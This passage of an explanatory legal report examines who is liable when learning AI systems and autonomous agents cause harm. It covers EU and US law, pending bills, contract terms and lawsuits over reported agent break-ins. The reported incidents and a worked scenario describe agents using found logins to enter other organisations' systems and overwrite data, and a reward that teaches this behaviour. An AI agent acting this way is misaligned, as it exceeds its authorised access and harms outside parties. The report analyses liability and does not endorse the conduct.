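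A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The vendor of the dosing system therefore couldn't excuse an overdose by showing that the system had learned the dose by itself. The patient would still have to prove a defect, and one low glucose reading might not be enough, because good treatment sometimes causes low readings too.

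The directive also extends liability beyond the date of sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update while the product was within their control, and being able to send updates counts as control. Suppose the vendor sells a safe version in January 2027. In June it releases an update, learned from hospital data, that gives too much insulin to patients with kidney disease. The vendor cannot escape liability by showing that the January version was safe. If it could have corrected the fault in July and didn't, it is also liable for the missing correction. According to the preamble, this additional liability does not apply if the vendor supplied a correction and the hospital failed to install it.

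The development-risk defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The relevant period continues after the sale if the product stays within the manufacturer's control. The test is objective, so a vendor can't defend itself by showing that its own engineers missed a published warning. Exploration makes the defence harder to use, because a company that programs random doses knows some of them will be wrong. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive.

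Proving that a learning system is defective would be nearly impossible without the developer's records. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely. A vendor that didn't log its system's action probabilities may find it hard to rebut such a presumption.

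Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. The cyclist in the earlier example, hit by a patient who was using the dosing system at home, could claim against the vendor. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed for the July break-in even if the directive had already applied. A company in its position has to use national rules on fault or contract. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims against AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

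### Negligence and product liability in the United States

Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that it may not be clear under existing US law who is liable when agents hack. Civil claims would most likely rest on negligence, according to The Indian Express. Experts at the October panel that Keith covered explained that the claimant must prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

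A developer's argument that it could not have foreseen what its agent did is getting weaker. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so a developer that now gives an agent in training unrestricted internet access will struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable.

Proving a recognised injury may be harder. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. For this reason, California's Supreme Court refused in 2019 to let businesses near a large gas leak recover their lost income. A company that spends $300,000 checking its servers after an agent's intrusion, but finds nothing missing, could face the same objection.

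Product liability requires a product, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). That ruling helps people harmed by a released agent, but it is much less useful to people harmed by an unreleased model during training, because the company hasn't sold anyone a product.

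### Hacking law and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, seems to cover a break-in. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts towards that sum, so the company that spent $300,000 checking its servers would qualify.

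But the company has to show that somebody intended the access. When an agent tries a password it found online, its developer's staff may not know the password exists. The Indian Express reports law firms' view that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. A claimant would have a stronger case if staff knew agents were entering outside systems and let the run continue. A victim also can't sue a developer under the CFAA for designing the agent's software negligently.

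Amazon has had difficulty using this law even against agents that people were directing. It sued Perplexity, an AI search company, claiming that Perplexity's agents had covertly accessed private Amazon customer accounts. On 5 August 2026, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, though this was not a final judgment. The ruling is little guide to trial actions in training because, unlike Perplexity's agents, an agent that enters a stranger's server for its own task has no user who could have given permission.

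Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new claim, and defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility. A claimant suing under California's hacking law still has to prove that the company acted knowingly.

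### Two Senate bills

Two bills from Republican Senator Josh Hawley would change this in different ways. He announced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Democrat Chris Murphy on 1 October 2026, and introduced the AI LEAD Act with Democrat Dick Durbin a year earlier. The table relies on MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* and a later MeriTalk report for the newer bill, and on FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* for the older one.

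| | AI Agent Accountability Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Computer hacking | Harm from AI products in general |
| Developer is liable if | It knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and did not implement reasonable safeguards | The product had a design flaw, lacked a warning, broke an express warranty, or was defective or unreasonably dangerous |
| Party running the agent is liable if | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | It substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |
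| Type of liability | Civil and criminal | Civil |
| Progress | Still a proposal in November 2026 | Introduced on 29 September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |

The Accountability Act would be more useful to a company hacked by an agent during training, because it covers running an agent as well as selling one. A developer that trains its own agent would be responsible in both roles. The LEAD Act would be more useful to a patient or customer harmed by a released product, since it isn't limited to hacking.

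Neither bill clearly covers an accident that happens despite good safeguards. A court applying the Accountability Act could find the filter in the earlier coding-agent example reasonable, and the developer would then owe nothing for the accidents the filter missed. Under the LEAD Act, the victim could still argue that the agent was defective, though a court might also consider the filter in deciding that.

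The Accountability Act's standard for whoever runs an agent is also unclear. A program has no state of mind in law, so a court would have to decide what it means for an agent to cause damage "recklessly". But Hawley said that users would be liable if they deployed agents recklessly, which suggests that the test concerns the user's conduct.

Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity, and mentions a House proposal, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, that would also create legal claims over hacking by agents. Democrats will hold both chambers, with 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need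 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so some Republicans besides Hawley would have to agree. MeriTalk reports that President Trump, who could veto a bill, has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation.

### What contracts can and cannot move

Companies that sell AI systems already use contracts to move much of the cost to business customers. Reworked, a workplace technology publication, reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate and excludes liability for consequential losses, such as a customer's missed sales. Providers also typically cap damages at the fees for the preceding 12 months. OpenAI supplies its services "as is". Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed large provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

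Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has terms specifically for agents. According to PromptArmor's *how vendors deflect liability for ai risk*, the terms make customers primarily responsible for reviewing and approving every action the AI generates. Customers also appear to have to indemnify Splunk (cover its costs) if a claim arises because they failed to apply the required oversight. Splunk seems to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. Customers may not have enough staff to review every action a busy agent generates.

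Suppose a customer pays a vendor $2,000 a month for a coding agent, and a trial action does $40,000 of damage to a stranger, who sues the customer and wins the full amount. If the contract lets the customer recover any of this from the vendor, the cap limits recovery to $24,000, so the customer bears at least $16,000 of the loss. If the stranger sues the vendor instead, and the customer has promised to indemnify the vendor, the customer may have to pay all $40,000.

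These clauses don't bind the stranger, because a contract can take away rights only from those who agree to it. She can sue the vendor for the whole $40,000 however low the cap is, and the vendor then has to seek the money from its customer under the indemnity. If the customer is bankrupt, the indemnity is worthless and the vendor bears the loss. Vendors therefore have a reason to build good safeguards even when their contracts seem to put all the risk on others, particularly if their customers are small.

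The law also restricts such clauses between the parties themselves. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, even if she accepted the terms when she bought the product. California doesn't enforce clauses that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill (*S. 2937*, 2025), would go further for businesses. It has a separate part on "unconscionable liability limitations".

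A deployer can't avoid liability by claiming that its agent is a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for a wrong answer that the chatbot on its website had given a passenger. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer.

### Lawsuits and regulators' inquiries

Hugging Face has the clearest claim against OpenAI, but its chief executive has said that he has no plans to sue. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's hacking and unfair competition laws. Its complaint cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

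LASST has to show that the break-in harmed LASST itself. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert staff from other work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance, but the company whose servers the agents entered would be in a much stronger position. LASST wants a court order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and changes how OpenAI develops them. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit" and was still contesting it in November, according to Dickinson Wright.

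Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Eight other states sued OpenAI in mid-October under consumer protection laws, but that case concerns young users' safety and mental health, not trial actions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic the day after the eight states sued. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested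 in September that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests result in hacks.

That is his opinion. The FTC's main power is to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could argue that a company misled customers about its safeguards or failed to take reasonable precautions. But since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC usually can't go straight to court for money to compensate victims in such cases. Its inquiry could force a developer to change how it trains agents and still leave a hacked company without payment. If the inquiry's documents became public, they could help private claimants because they might show what the developer's staff knew and when.

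### One trial action in three versions

Suppose a coding agent needs sample data for a task and finds a database login in a public file. It tries the login to find out whether it works, then runs a command to test whether it can create a table. The command overwrites the order records of a small online shop. The shop loses $40,000 and has no contract with anyone involved.

If the harm happens during training, the developer would probably have to pay. It set the reward, ran the agent and gave it internet access, so no customer shares the blame. In the United States, the shop would probably claim negligence, arguing that the developer should have tested whether the agent could reach outside addresses. The shop's claim should be stronger because records were erased than it would be for financial loss alone, though courts don't always treat data as property. A hacking claim would depend on what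 the developer's staff knew, and a product liability claim would probably fail because the model was unreleased. The shop couldn't use the new EU directive either, because it is a business and the developer never placed the model on the market.

A contractor that set up the test may share the cost. Meta blamed a break-in by one of its models on a mistake by Irregular, an outside company whose set-up had given the model internet access. If a contractor made a similar mistake here, the shop could sue the developer, and the developer could try to recover some of the money from the contractor.

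Now suppose a software company uses the released agent, whose weights no longer change, and one of the company's programmers sets the task. The software company will probably bear most of the cost in the end, though the shop may collect from the developer first. A court would ask what each of them could have prevented. Most of the fault is the software company's if it had switched off a setting that requires approval before the agent uses a new login, and the developer's if the developer knew that the agent often tried logins it found and didn't warn anyone.

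If the court assigns 70% of the shop's $40,000 loss to the developer and 30% to the software company, their shares are $28,000 and $12,000. An indemnity in the contract could make the software company pay the developer's share too. In some states, the shop can collect the full $40,000 from either of them, and the two then settle their shares between themselves. The greatest uncertainty is whether the court treats the agent as a product, because the shop would then have to prove a defect rather than show who was careless.

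In the last version, the developer keeps training the agent on the reactions of the software company's programmers. They accept finished tasks without seeing where the data came from, so their approval rewards the agent for trying logins it finds, and a new checkpoint tries them far more often. Again, the developer would probably pay, because it chose a reward that ignored how the agent got its data, and it released the checkpoint. The programmers' approval doesn't make them responsible for behavior they couldn't see. But if the software company had noticed the behavior and kept using the agent, it would probably share the cost.

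The answer changes if the software company retrained its own copy of the agent. The company would then have chosen the reward itself, and under the AI LEAD Act it could be liable for substantially modifying the agent. The new EU directive also treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use. The shop still couldn't claim under the directive, but a private person could if the agent had erased their family photographs.

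To win against the developer in this last version, the shop has to prove that learning changed the agent's behaviour. It would need the logs from before and after the update, the reward settings and a record of which checkpoint ran the command, all of which the developer holds. A US court can order the developer to hand over these records once the shop has sued, provided the developer kept them.
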